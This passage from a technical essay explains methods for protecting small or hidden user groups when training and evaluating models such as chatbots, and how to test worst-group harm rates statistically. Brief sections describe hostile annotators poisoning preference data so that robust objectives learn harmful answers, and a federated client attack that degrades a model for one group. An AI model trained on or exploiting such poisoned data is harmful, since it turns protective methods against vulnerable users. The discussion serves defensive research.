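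In each round, the server sends the clients the model's parameters and the threshold. Each client updates both over several training steps, and the server averages the results. Papadaki and colleagues use a smoothed version of $(x)_+$ because the kink at zero would complicate the convergence proof. A round needs only one exchange of messages and no group labels, whereas FedMinMax, which some of the same researchers proposed in 2022, needs a group label for each example.

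The guarantee covers any group above the minimum size, including one defined only after the model is in use. But Papadaki and colleagues note that if the minimum is below some critical size, the objective can lead to a model that gives every answer the same probability, as in the coin-toss example. The critical size depends on how unpredictable the data are, so noisy data make small groups harder to protect.

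### Small groups and small batches

Neural networks train on small random batches, and a batch may contain no one from the worst-served group. With $\alpha=1\%$ and 64 examples per batch, 53% of batches contain no member of a group of that size. The developer can still compute CVaR within a batch, but with so few examples it is just the highest loss, which in those batches comes from someone outside the group.

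Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, worked out how large the resulting error can be. On average, the CVaR of a batch is too low, by an amount of at most the order of

$$B\,\min\Big\{1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha n_b}}\Big\}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $n_b$ is now the number of examples in a batch. For 64 examples and $\alpha=1\%$, this is $B$, so the bound guarantees nothing. Getting it down to a tenth of $B$ takes 10,000 examples per batch. For a group of 0.07%, the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, it would take about 143,000.

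A developer can avoid this bias by keeping one threshold $\eta$ from batch to batch and updating it along with the model. Most batches then contribute little, while an occasional high loss is multiplied by $1/\alpha$, which makes training noisy. The number of gradient calculations needed for this method's guarantee is proportional to $1/\alpha^2$. For convex losses, Levy and colleagues reduced this to $1/\alpha$ and proved that no method can do fundamentally better. Protecting groups of 1% may therefore take 100 times as much computation as training on the average loss.

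In their experiments on handwritten digits and photographs, the error from small batches was negligible even with ten examples per batch. The bound describes the worst case, and many datasets are easier. But the experiments used linear models, so they are limited evidence that the error would also be negligible when tuning a large language model for a very small group.

### Weighting only recognisable patterns

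CVaR can raise the weight of any set of examples, however unrelated they are. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, allow only sets that a simple model can recognise. Their method, ARL, trains a second model, the adversary, to predict from an example's input and label whether the main model will do badly on it. The adversary's output $f$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight:

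$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j,y_j)}$$

Training alternates between the two models. The adversary adjusts $f$ to raise the weighted loss, and the main model adjusts its parameters to lower it. The 1 in the formula keeps every example's weight above zero. A linear adversary worked best, presumably because it could not single out individual errors.

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on the Adult income data, the LSAC data on law-school admissions, and the COMPAS data on reoffending. They defined groups by race and sex, and used these groups only to evaluate the models. The table gives the AUC for the worst group, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

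| Dataset | Average training | Chi-squared | Chi-squared, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL did better than the chi-squared method on all three datasets, but it beat average training only on Adult and LSAC, by about one percentage point. The researchers suggest that it failed to do so on COMPAS because its labels are noisy and its groups are hard to recognise. A linear model could predict race with an accuracy of 0.90 in Adult and 0.94 in LSAC, but only 0.61 in COMPAS. Even the high figures may overstate how recognisable the groups are, because always guessing the largest group would also score well.

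For a chatbot, the method could help people whose messages give some clue to their situation, such as mentions of sleepless nights and sudden grand plans. If a group's messages look like everyone else's, the adversary cannot distinguish the group, and Lahoti and colleagues do not claim the method helps in that case.

### Why bad data attract weight

A mislabelled example usually has a high loss, because a model that has learned the task correctly predicts a different label. An example from a group that the model serves badly usually has a high loss too, so a method that uses only losses raises the weight of both.

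Hostile contributors could exploit this. Suppose 0.1% of the comparisons in preference tuning come from people who deliberately mark harmful answers as better. In average training, they have 0.1% of the weight. Under CVaR with $\alpha=1\%$, they could have 10% of the weight, or all of it if they supplied 1% of the comparisons. An objective meant to protect a vulnerable group would then train the model to produce harmful answers. Hashimoto and colleagues recognised this danger and left open whether a method could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to bad data.

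*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect on the COMPAS data. With the original 5,049 training examples, CVaR and the chi-squared objective gave lower and less stable accuracy than average training, both overall and for the worst group. Both methods became stable and accurate when the researchers removed 1,000 examples on which an ordinary model had the highest losses. When they then reversed 20% of the remaining labels, average training got slightly worse and the two robust methods got much worse. The label-reversal test is better evidence, because the 1,000 removed examples may have included difficult but genuine cases.

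Lahoti and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added false labels to the Adult data. The chi-squared method, set to protect groups of 20%, did about as well as ARL until the share of false labels passed 20%. After that, its accuracy for women dropped sharply, while ARL's results worsened less.

### DORO and its cost to real minorities

DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) discards the examples with the highest losses before it looks for the worst group. In each batch, it sorts the losses, drops the top fraction $\varepsilon$, and computes CVaR or the chi-squared objective on the rest. An example dropped from one batch can return in a later one if its loss has fallen.

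The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for a small network on COMPAS, an image network on CelebA's celebrity photographs, and BERT on toxic comments.

| Dataset | Average training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

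DORO improved the worst group's accuracy in all six comparisons, though some of the gains are smaller than the margins of error. The paper states that it also improved average accuracy every time, but average accuracy in the chi-squared comparison on CelebA fell from 83.9% to 82.2%. Training on the average loss reached 95.0%, so all of these methods gave up a lot of average accuracy to help the worst group. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 88.9% in the worst group on CelebA while keeping a higher average. That experiment used a larger network and four groups instead of 16, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training without group labels lowers accuracy substantially.

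The discarded fraction may also contain conversations from the people the method should protect. In the example with 10,000 conversations, dropping the top 0.01% removes only the garbled one, and CVaR with $\alpha=1\%$ falls to exactly 2, the hidden group's loss. Dropping the top 1% also removes 99 of the group's 100 conversations. CVaR then falls to about 0.52, and training would almost ignore the group.

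Zhai and colleagues' results on CelebA are consistent with this. As they raised $\varepsilon$, worst-group accuracy rose, peaked at $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$, and then fell. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so setting $\varepsilon$ to 1% could in principle discard all of it.

Their theory gives little protection to groups this small. The paper bounds the worst group's loss by the larger of two quantities. The first is three times the DORO objective. The second is

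$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is a limit on the mean squared loss over the clean data. With $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 1%, this is about $30\sigma$. But the mean loss of a group of 1% can never exceed $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha=10\sigma$, whatever the training method, so the bound adds nothing. It becomes informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.11%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at the simple task of estimating a mean from contaminated data.

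The developer also has to choose $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$ and when to stop training. Zhai and colleagues chose them using a validation set with group labels. They tried several ways to choose without labels and found none satisfactory. The best $\alpha$ on CelebA was about 25%, far above the smallest group's true share, so knowing that group's size would not have been enough to choose it. These experiments therefore show what is possible when the training data lack group labels but the developer can label a smaller validation set.

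Zhai and colleagues present DORO as a positive answer to Hashimoto and colleagues' open question, but this holds only when bad data have higher losses than the real minority. If both have the same losses, no rule based on losses alone can tell them apart.

### Servers that discard unusual clients

Federated learning's defences against bad data can undo the protection of small groups. A server cannot inspect the clients' examples, so it may reject updates that look unusual. One such rule, Krum, discards models that are far from their nearest neighbours. Another, the trimmed mean, drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Worst-client methods instead raise the influence of clients whose data differ from the rest.

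Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, showed the conflict with six honest clients learning a simple logical rule. One client held the only examples of a certain type. Both defences rejected that client's updates, and accuracy on its data fell from 100% to 50%, while accuracy on the combined data fell only from 100% to 92%. Reweighting cannot help a client if the server discards its updates.

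Having no defence is also risky. Rance and Svoboda designed an attack in which one client submits parameters that make the shared model worse for a chosen group. It widened the accuracy gap by 53 percentage points on the Adult data, with ten clients and women as the target. With Krum or the trimmed mean, the gap changed by less than two points. Without an attack, the two defences widened the gap on the same data by only 0.5 and 2.0 points. A defence was clearly worthwhile for that dataset, and the severe loss for an honest minority comes from an example the researchers constructed. They argue that the problem is general, because an honest client with rare data and an attacker can submit the same parameters, and the server has nothing else to judge them by.

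They also tried a defence that rejects updates if they make the model less fair. It nearly eliminated the effect of the attack in an image task. But in another constructed test, without an attacker, it cut accuracy on an unusual client's data from 100% to 75%, because learning from that client would have made the model less fair at first, then fairer. The server also needs a list of the groups to compare, and a hidden group is not on it. In centralised training, reviewers could at least read the highest-loss examples and decide which are genuine. They can't do this in federated learning because the examples never leave the clients.

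## Unknown groups: inferring membership from data

A developer can guess which users belong together and train on the worst of the guessed groups, instead of guarding every subset above a minimum size. This requires an assumption about what the groups look like. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) points out that any classifier that makes mistakes has some grouping on which its worst-group accuracy is zero. If a chatbot causes harm in 100 of 10,000 conversations, those 100 form a group with a harm rate of 100%. A chatbot that causes harm in only five has the same worst-group result, so the objective cannot rank the two.

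Members of the groups people care about usually have something in common besides the failure. Different researchers have assumed that the members are among a first model's mistakes, that they lie close together in a network's internal representation, that a classifier can learn to recognise them from a few examples, that the developer knows their share of the population, or that recorded traits such as age and sex predict membership.

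### A first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, relies on the first of these assumptions. It has two stages.

1. Train a model on the average loss, stop early, and collect the training examples that it gets wrong. Without early stopping, the network might fit every example and leave this error set empty.
2. Train a new model on data in which each example from the error set appears $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

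On the Waterbirds photographs, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. Group DRO, which used a group label on every training example, reached 91.4%. On average across four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between training on average loss and group DRO. The share ranged from 48% on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI to 95% on toxic comments, where balancing the toxic and non-toxic examples worked about as well. Overall accuracy fell on all four datasets, with the largest drop on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

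Most of the error set comes from outside the worst group. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 88% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set, so their share of the total weight stays below about 19% however large $\lambda$ is. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up 2.2% of the error set, which may be why JTT helped least there.

When Liu and colleagues replaced each photograph in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. It fell by 6 points when they removed waterbirds on water from the error set, even though average training already performed well on that group. JTT therefore seems to work by changing the mix of groups and labels, and partly by giving more weight to the rarer label.

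Keeping the error set fixed also helps. CVaR training reselects the highest-loss examples at every step, and on Waterbirds the worst group's share of them varied between 1% and 10%. Updating JTT's error set every 20 passes over the data lowered its worst-group accuracy to 72.1%.

JTT uses no group labels in training, but it needs them for tuning. When its settings were chosen by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than that of a model trained to minimise average loss and tuned with group labels. Tuning can work with few labels. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation photographs were enough, though half as many were not. But a developer can label photographs by group only after realising that the group exists.

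A mistake may also mean that the label is wrong. In *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-Play*, Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) divide a model's expected error into noise, which would remain even with the best possible predictor, and two parts that reflect what the model has failed to learn. To separate them, they train several models on different portions of the data. For each example, they compare the predictions of the models trained on it with those of the models trained without it.

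Suppose an annotator has marked a harmless reply as harmful. The models that trained on this example and the models that didn't should both call it harmless, so they agree and the example gets a low score. If the reply instead comes from a rare kind of conversation, the models that trained on it should do better than the others, so they disagree and the example gets a high score. This fails if the models memorise wrong labels, so they need early stopping or a similar restraint. The researchers use the scores to help decide which new examples to label.

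### Clusters in a network's representation

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) assumes that hidden groups form separate clusters in the activations of a network's last hidden layer. The reasoning is that the network's prediction depends only on these activations, so if two groups with the same correct answer had the same distribution of activations, the network would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the activations differ in some way, but not necessarily that the groups form separate clusters.

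Their method, GEORGE, trains an ordinary network, compresses its activations to fewer dimensions and clusters the examples within each class. It then trains a second network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters, so they divided the data more finely and discarded clusters that looked spurious. They used no group labels, even for tuning, and chose the final model by its accuracy on the worst cluster.

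On CelebA, GEORGE raised accuracy for blond men, the worst group, from 40.3% to 53.7%. Group DRO with the true labels reached 89.3%. On Waterbirds the rise was from 63.3% to 76.2%. (The paper's headline gain of up to 22 points comes from a Waterbirds validation set that contained more of the rare groups.)

The CelebA clusters matched the true groups poorly. In every run, one cluster held at least 88% of the blond men, but blond men made up as little as 14% of that cluster. With average training, accuracy in the worst cluster was 56.7%, more than 16 points higher than in the worst true group.

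The same dilution can hide harm. Suppose that a group with a 20% harm rate makes up a quarter of a cluster, and that the other members have a rate of 2%. The cluster's rate is

$$0.25\times 20\%+0.75\times 2\%=6.5\%$$

If another cluster has a rate of 7%, the objective will upweight that one instead. Even if it upweights the diluted cluster, three quarters of the extra weight goes to people who did not need it. The cluster's rate is also an average, so it can improve while the group's rate gets worse.

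Better features can solve the problem. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the CelebA photographs with features from a large pretrained image network, blond men made up at least 93% of one cluster, and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%. But these features did worse than the original ones on the other datasets, and the researchers had no automatic way to choose between the two.

Clustering can identify a group on which a model performs poorly, even when training on the clusters doesn't help that group. A network that distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions had an AUC of 0.957 overall. Nearly half of the benign photographs contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, clustering also separated out benign lesions that had needed a biopsy, on which the AUC was 0.875. Training on the clusters barely changed this figure, to 0.876. Still, a hospital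 that knew about this group could set a safer threshold for its members.

Jain and colleagues infer groups by estimating how much each training example affects the model's prediction on each validation example. They assume that predictions for a hidden group depend on different training examples than predictions for the rest of the data. Their method, AUTO-D3M, needs no group labels. It uses these differences to split each class in two, then removes the training examples that most harm the model's performance on the part where it does worse. On CelebA hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 83.8%.

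This takes a lot of computation, since the estimates used 100 models, each trained on half of the data. The size of the worse-served part was also set to 35% of each class, which would heavily dilute a group of 1%. Comparisons between papers are unreliable too. Jain and colleagues report 63.6% for JTT on Waterbirds, 23 points below the original result.

### A classifier trained on a few labelled members

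A few group labels can help a great deal. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the developer can name the groups and label a few members of each. A classifier trained on these labels assigns a group to every unlabelled example, and group DRO then trains the main model using these assignments. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent with 32 labelled training examples per group and another 32 per group for tuning.

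| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | None | None | 60.6 | 39.7 |
| GEORGE | None | None | 76.2 | 53.7 |
| JTT | None | Validation set | 88.0 | 77.8 |
| BARACK | 32 per group | 32 per group | 89.6 | 83.8 |
| Group DRO | All | All | 90.9 | 89.3 |

For CelebA's four groups, this meant 128 labels among 162,770 training photographs. The group classifier was correct about 86% of the time in its worst group, so the main model worked despite a fair number of errors in the inferred groups.

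The theory is less encouraging for small groups. Let $r$ be the classifier's highest error rate in any group, $q$ the rarest group's share of the population and $n$ the number of training examples. Sohoni and colleagues proved that the worst-group loss exceeds its lowest achievable value by at most the order of

$$\frac{r}{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}$$

If the classifier has a 10% error rate and the group is 1% of users, the first term is 10, which guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.1 requires an error rate of 0.1%.

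When a group is rare, most of the users a classifier flags as members can be outsiders. If 100 of 10,000 users belong to the group, a classifier that is 90% accurate for both members and outsiders flags 90 members and 990 outsiders, so only one flagged user in twelve is a member. If the harm rate is 20% for members and 2% for outsiders, the rate among flagged users is 3.5%.

Part of this problem does not arise in the benchmarks because the classifier also receives the correct answer to the main task. If a photograph is labeled as showing a blond person, the classifier only has to decide between man and woman. When the classifier did not receive this answer, the main model's worst-group accuracy often fell by 10 points or more. A chatbot's developer usually has no similar information to help infer whether a user is isolated or in debt.

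Finding the labelled members can also take a lot of work. If a group makes up 0.07% of users, a reviewer who picks users at random has to assess about 46,000 to find 32 members, and as many again for the validation set. Better use of unlabelled data reduces the number of labelled members required. Sohoni and colleagues tested a semi-supervised classifier, which also learns from unlabelled examples, on a task of telling photographs of animals from those of vehicles, with only eight labels per group. The classifier's worst-group accuracy rose from 42.9% to 83.7%, and the main model's rose from 90.4% to 94.0%.

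### All assignments that fit known proportions

Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, deliberately avoid guessing who belongs to which group. They assume that the developer knows each group's share of the data, and they train against the worst assignment that fits:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\hat g\in C}\;\max_k\;L_k(\theta,\hat g)$$

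Here $\hat g$ assigns every example to a group, and $L_k$ is the mean loss of the examples in group $k$ under that assignment. The permitted set $C$ contains the assignments that match every known label and put each group's share within a small tolerance of its known value. If $C$ contains the true assignment, the objective is never lower than the true worst-group loss.

If the group proportions are known exactly but no conversations are labelled, the worst assignment puts the highest-loss conversations in the smallest group, so the objective is CVaR at that group's share. Labels make the objective less pessimistic, but many are needed. In a set of 10,000 conversations where the smallest group makes up 1%, labelling a random tenth of the data identifies about ten of that group's conversations. The worst assignment can still fill the other 90 places with the highest-loss unlabelled conversations,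 whichever group they come from.

With about 10% of the labels, the method raised accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group from 60% to 65%, compared with 83% for group DRO with every label. Hashimoto and colleagues' approach, which uses no group labels in training, also reached 65%. Only five of the labelled photographs came from the smallest group, whereas BARACK had 32 from each group. Lokhande and colleagues used labelled validation data to take the five settings with the highest overall accuracy and choose the one that did best for the minority.

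If the developer estimates the proportions from the labelled examples, the method also assumes that labels are missing completely at random, which is doubtful for sensitive traits. Suppose that 1% of users are in a mental-health crisis but only 0.5% of those who answer a question about it say so. If the tolerance is less than half a percentage point, the true assignment falls outside the permitted set and the guarantee no longer holds. A larger tolerance restores the guarantee but makes the objective more pessimistic.

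### Latent groups from recorded traits

Sometimes a developer knows people's traits but not which combinations of them matter. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) presents ROME, a method that learns groups from the data while it trains the model. It assumes that a few latent groups underlie the data and that traits such as sex, race and income help predict who belongs to each.

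The main version has several small networks, called experts, and a gating network that decides how much each expert contributes to a prediction. The gating network sees the sensitive traits, and the experts see only the other information. Each expert stands for one latent group, and training minimises

$$0.95\,L_{\text{average}}+0.05\,\max_j L_j$$

where $L_j$ is the loss of latent group $j$, with each person's error multiplied by their degree of membership.

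On the Communities and Crime data, ROME's mean squared error in the worst group was 0.0271, compared with 0.0298 for the best rival method that did not predict directly from sensitive traits. An ordinary network given those traits as inputs had an error of 0.0285, so part of ROME's advantage comes from using information its rivals lacked. On US census data, the ordinary network did slightly better than ROME, with 0.0046 against 0.0047. These are errors in predicting numbers and have no direct connection with harm.

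The researchers defined the evaluation groups by sensitive traits and did not use them as labels in training. They kept the weight at 0.05 for all three datasets, but it is unclear from the main text whether they used labelled validation data to choose the other settings.

Training can also lower the worst-group term in ROME's loss without improving predictions, by spreading people more evenly across the latent groups. With four groups, a person who belongs wholly to one contributes their full error to that group's loss. If the gating network spreads everyone evenly over all four, each group's loss is only a quarter of the average error.

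A simpler version for linear models worked on simulated data, but on real data it sometimes failed to converge or found groups that were nearly the same. The main version also needs the sensitive traits when the model is in use, because the gating network takes them as input, so it is unsuitable for a chatbot that knows nothing about the user.

### What randomised labels cost

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, directly measured how incorrect clusters harm a language model's training. Their version of group relative policy optimisation compares each answer's reward with past rewards from the same cluster of users, instead of with other answers to the same prompt, so that answers for a hard-to-please cluster are not always treated as failures. The method does not minimise the worst cluster's loss.

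The model was given a short list of films and had to pick the one a user watched next. The researchers sorted users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation, then assigned a growing share of the training examples to random clusters. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served clusters.

| Training method | Random cluster labels | Accuracy | Gap |
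|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 71.9% | 12.5 |
| By cluster | 0% | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| By cluster | 25% | 75.2% | 11.7 |
| By cluster | 50% | 74.3% | 12.0 |
| By cluster | 75% | 73.9% | 18.7 |
| By cluster | 100% | 72.0% | 18.4 |

The model kept about 63% of the gain in accuracy when half of the labels were random, and almost none when all of them were. The paper describes the gap as returning towards the level of standard training, but once three quarters of the labels were random, the gap was about 50% larger than it had been without any clusters. Bad guesses about group membership can therefore leave the worst-served users further behind even while average accuracy is still higher than before.

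A worst-group objective may respond differently to such errors. Sohoni and colleagues randomly changed true group labels until they had the same error rates as BARACK's predictions, then ran group DRO on them. In most settings the results were similar to BARACK's. Random errors dilute a group without systematically excluding the members whom the model serves worst, but a classifier that recognises only the most typical members could exclude them.

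### Language, dialect and location as stand-ins

Developers can often observe something related to membership, such as a message's language, dialect or country of origin. These signals are available both in training and when the model is in use, but they are useful only to the extent that they concentrate the group in some clusters. If people in a manic episode make up 1% of users in every country, grouping by country leaves them at 1% of each cluster. If the harm rate is 20% for them and 2% for everyone else, every cluster has a rate of about 2.2%.

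Language works best for inferring group membership when it causes the failure. For example, if a model complies with harmful requests in Latvian because its safety training did not carry over to that language, software can identify the affected group from the text. Even then, the categories must not be too broad, because a single class for low-resource languages would hide the gap between Latvian and Polish.

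Dialect is a weaker stand-in for race. In Haq and Saldías's experiment, Gemma 3's evasions depended far more on what users said about their race than on their dialect. A developer who used dialect to find Black users would therefore have missed most of the problem. Also, many Black users write in standard English, and some people who write in the dialect are not Black.

Location suits problems that depend on place, such as whether a chatbot gives a crisis line that works in the user's country. It is a much weaker indicator of a person's health, income or isolation, which vary widely within any country.

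A proxy for group membership can also be too indirect to describe a kind of person. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had book reviews but no user profiles, so they grouped the reviews by star rating. The same reader can give five stars to one book and one star to the next, so these clusters separate opinions about books more than they separate readers.

### Guesses about sensitive traits

Inferring membership creates information that users may have chosen not to give. Lokhande and colleagues warn that someone could misuse the inferred labels, that a wrong label misrepresents a person, and that even a correct one violates the privacy of someone who wanted to conceal the trait. They therefore train against all permitted assignments and never estimate the true one. Sohoni and colleagues reply that this caution leads to much lower worst-group accuracy.

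The methods differ in how much they expose about people. JTT produces only a list of examples that a model got wrong. GEORGE produces unnamed clusters, though someone who reads the conversations in a cluster may work out what its members have in common. BARACK guesses a named trait for every person in the data, and ROME needs the actual traits.

The risk is greater if the developer also infers membership while the chatbot is in use. A model that identifies a person at risk of self-harm can respond more safely, as in the earlier question about medicine. But the 90% accurate classifier flags 1,080 users, of whom 990 are not at risk and may get needlessly cautious replies, and it misses ten who are at risk. Wang and colleagues recommend that users be able to see their assigned group, change it or opt out. They also suggest that personalisation may be the wrong choice for safety-critical uses,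 where consistent behaviour can matter more.

Federated learning could limit the exposure during training. Each phone could run the group classifier locally and send its losses through secure aggregation, so the server would learn only the totals for each group. The guess would still exist on the phone, where someone else with access might find it. Because the server could not see which users the classifier had flagged, the developer would need volunteers with known membership to find out how often the classifier was wrong.

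## Testing whether the smallest groups became safer

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on the worst-group objective, and the measured harm rate in the smallest user group falls from 5% to 2%. The group may be safer, but chance, extra refusals or a judge that misses harmful answers could also explain the drop. To tell these explanations apart, the developer has to plan the test before training.

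### Choices to make before training

Before testing, the developer should write down the groups, the measure of harm and the minimum number of test requests needed as evidence about a group. A developer who picks the groups after seeing the results can nearly always find one that improved.

Developers also need separate data for training, for choosing settings and for the final test. Suppose they train 20 versions of a model, all with a true harm rate of 5% in the smallest group, and test each on 300 fresh requests. There is a 50% chance that at least one version gives eight or fewer harmful answers, an apparent rate of 2.7% or less. If the developer picks that version and reports its score from the same test, the apparent improvement is due to luck.

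Those requests should also resemble what members of the group ask. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that comparisons between groups may be invalid when selection affects who appears in the data. For instance, conversations that users report through a feedback button leave out people who never realised the advice was dangerous.

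### What a small sample can show

If the true harm rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 trials, this chance drops to 5% when $p$ is 0.99%. A group with no harmful answers in 300 trials could therefore still have a harm rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit, so it takes about 3,000 trials without a harmful answer to support a rate below 0.1%.

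The standard interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate, fails for rare events. When a test finds no failures, the interval has zero width, which would mean the developer knew the rate exactly. Al Hasan and Biswas report a harmful compliance rate of 0.30% for Llama-3-8B with a margin of 0.42 points, so their interval includes negative rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. For no failures in 300 trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.3%.

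Comparing two models takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2% with the usual 5% significance test, the developer needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05\times0.95+0.02\times0.98)}{(0.05-0.02)^2}\approx 585$$

requests from the group for each model. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. Giving both models the same requests can reduce these numbers, but requests built from a few templates can increase them, because similar requests tend to fail together. The formula also covers only the luck of the test sample. Two training runs with identical settings can produce different models, so the developer should repeat the training several times as well.

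Collecting 585 requests is feasible when the groups are languages. But if a group makes up 0.07% of users, a developer who sampled users at random would have to screen more than 830,000 of them to find 585 members.

An audit of a real system shows how little a test can establish about a very small group. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) examined a content-moderation system on 790 test items. The system wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 safe items whose language the software could not identify, compared with 4 of 46 in English. The true rate for the unidentified-language group could have been anywhere from 5% to 45%, and the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed. The group's error rate would have had to reach 45–50% for the researchers to be reasonably sure of detecting a difference.

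The developer can work out such limits in advance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, how extreme a result must be to count as evidence of a disparity. If a group is too small, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends recording it as unresolved instead of fair. The developer can then collect more data, pool related groups or examine how the system reaches its decisions.

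### The highest of many noisy rates

Worst-group results have a further problem, because the highest of many measured rates is usually too high. Suppose that 50 groups all have a true harm rate of 2%, and the developer tests each with 100 requests. The chance that a given group has six or more harmful answers is

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{5}\binom{100}{j}\,0.02^{\,j}\;0.98^{\,100-j}\approx 0.0155$$

and the chance that at least one of the 50 does is

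$$1-(1-0.0155)^{50}\approx 0.54$$

In about half of such tests, then, some group appears to have a harm rate of 6% or more, at least three times its true rate. If the developer retrains the model and tests only that group again, its expected rate is 2% even if the training changed nothing. That would be a drop of at least two thirds, caused only by chance having raised the first measurement. A fair comparison tests the original and retrained models on new requests after the developer has chosen the group.

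The gap between the best and worst groups is inflated in the same way. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* simulated ten languages, each with a true error rate of 10%. The expected gap was 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per language and 4.6 with 400. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) points out that 40 language groups can therefore appear more unequal than 15 age groups even when the true differences are the same.

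One remedy is to widen the intervals so that all of them are likely to be correct at once. For 50 groups, the simplest method is to use 99.9% intervals, which keeps the chance that any of them is wrong to at most 5% (50 × 0.1%). For a group with a true failure rate of 2% and six failures in 100 requests, the ordinary 95% interval of 2.8% to 12.5% excludes the true rate, but the 99.9% interval of 1.7% to 18.9% includes it. At this stricter level, detecting a fall from 5% to 2% takes about 1,270 requests per group for each model instead of 585.

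Shrinkage instead moves each group's rate towards the overall rate, and moves it furthest where the data are scarce:

$$\hat H_k=\bar H+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_k^2}\,(h_k-\bar H)$$

Here $h_k$ is the measured rate in group $k$, $\bar H$ is the overall rate, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of the group's measured rate. If $\tau$ is one percentage point and the overall rate is 2%, the estimate for a group with a measured rate of 6% is 3.4% with 100 trials and 5.3% with 1,000. More elaborate versions use what groups have in common. *SureMap* (2024) estimates all the groups' rates jointly, and *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

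Shrinkage can also make a serious safety problem look milder than it is. If a small group's true failure rate is 6%, its estimate still shrinks to about 3.4%. The developer should therefore publish the raw rate and its interval next to the adjusted rate.

To test the gap between languages, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends shuffling the outcomes among the languages many times and recording the gap each time, which shows how large a gap chance alone would produce. The common alternative is a bootstrap interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the test data. In simulations with a true gap of 10 points, the bootstrap interval included that gap only 64–76% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

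### Every group, at equal cost

A table of results should give the change in harmful compliance and over-refusal for every group, along with the average change in each. The maximum alone can't reveal levelling down, and a combined score can hide a trade of one failure for another. A small loss of helpfulness can also be misleading. Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's small loss in some languages to safeguards that often failed to engage, so those users kept their helpful answers but received less protection.

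The developer also has to show that the worst-group objective itself caused the improvement. This requires at least three other models trained from the same starting point: one on the average loss, one with balanced sampling, and one with extra data for the weak group. Balanced sampling may do nearly as well as the worst-group objective, since it gave most of the benefit of group DRO in two of the earlier image experiments.

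Equal cost means the same total budget for computing, data and labels. A worst-group method may need a reference model, several trial runs and a group label on every example. A developer training on the average loss could spend that money on more Latvian requests and expert-written answers. Each method should also get the same number of tuning attempts and use its own best settings. For example, early stopping suits group DRO but not average training, so stopping both early would exaggerate the benefit of the worst-group objective.

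### Searching for groups nobody named

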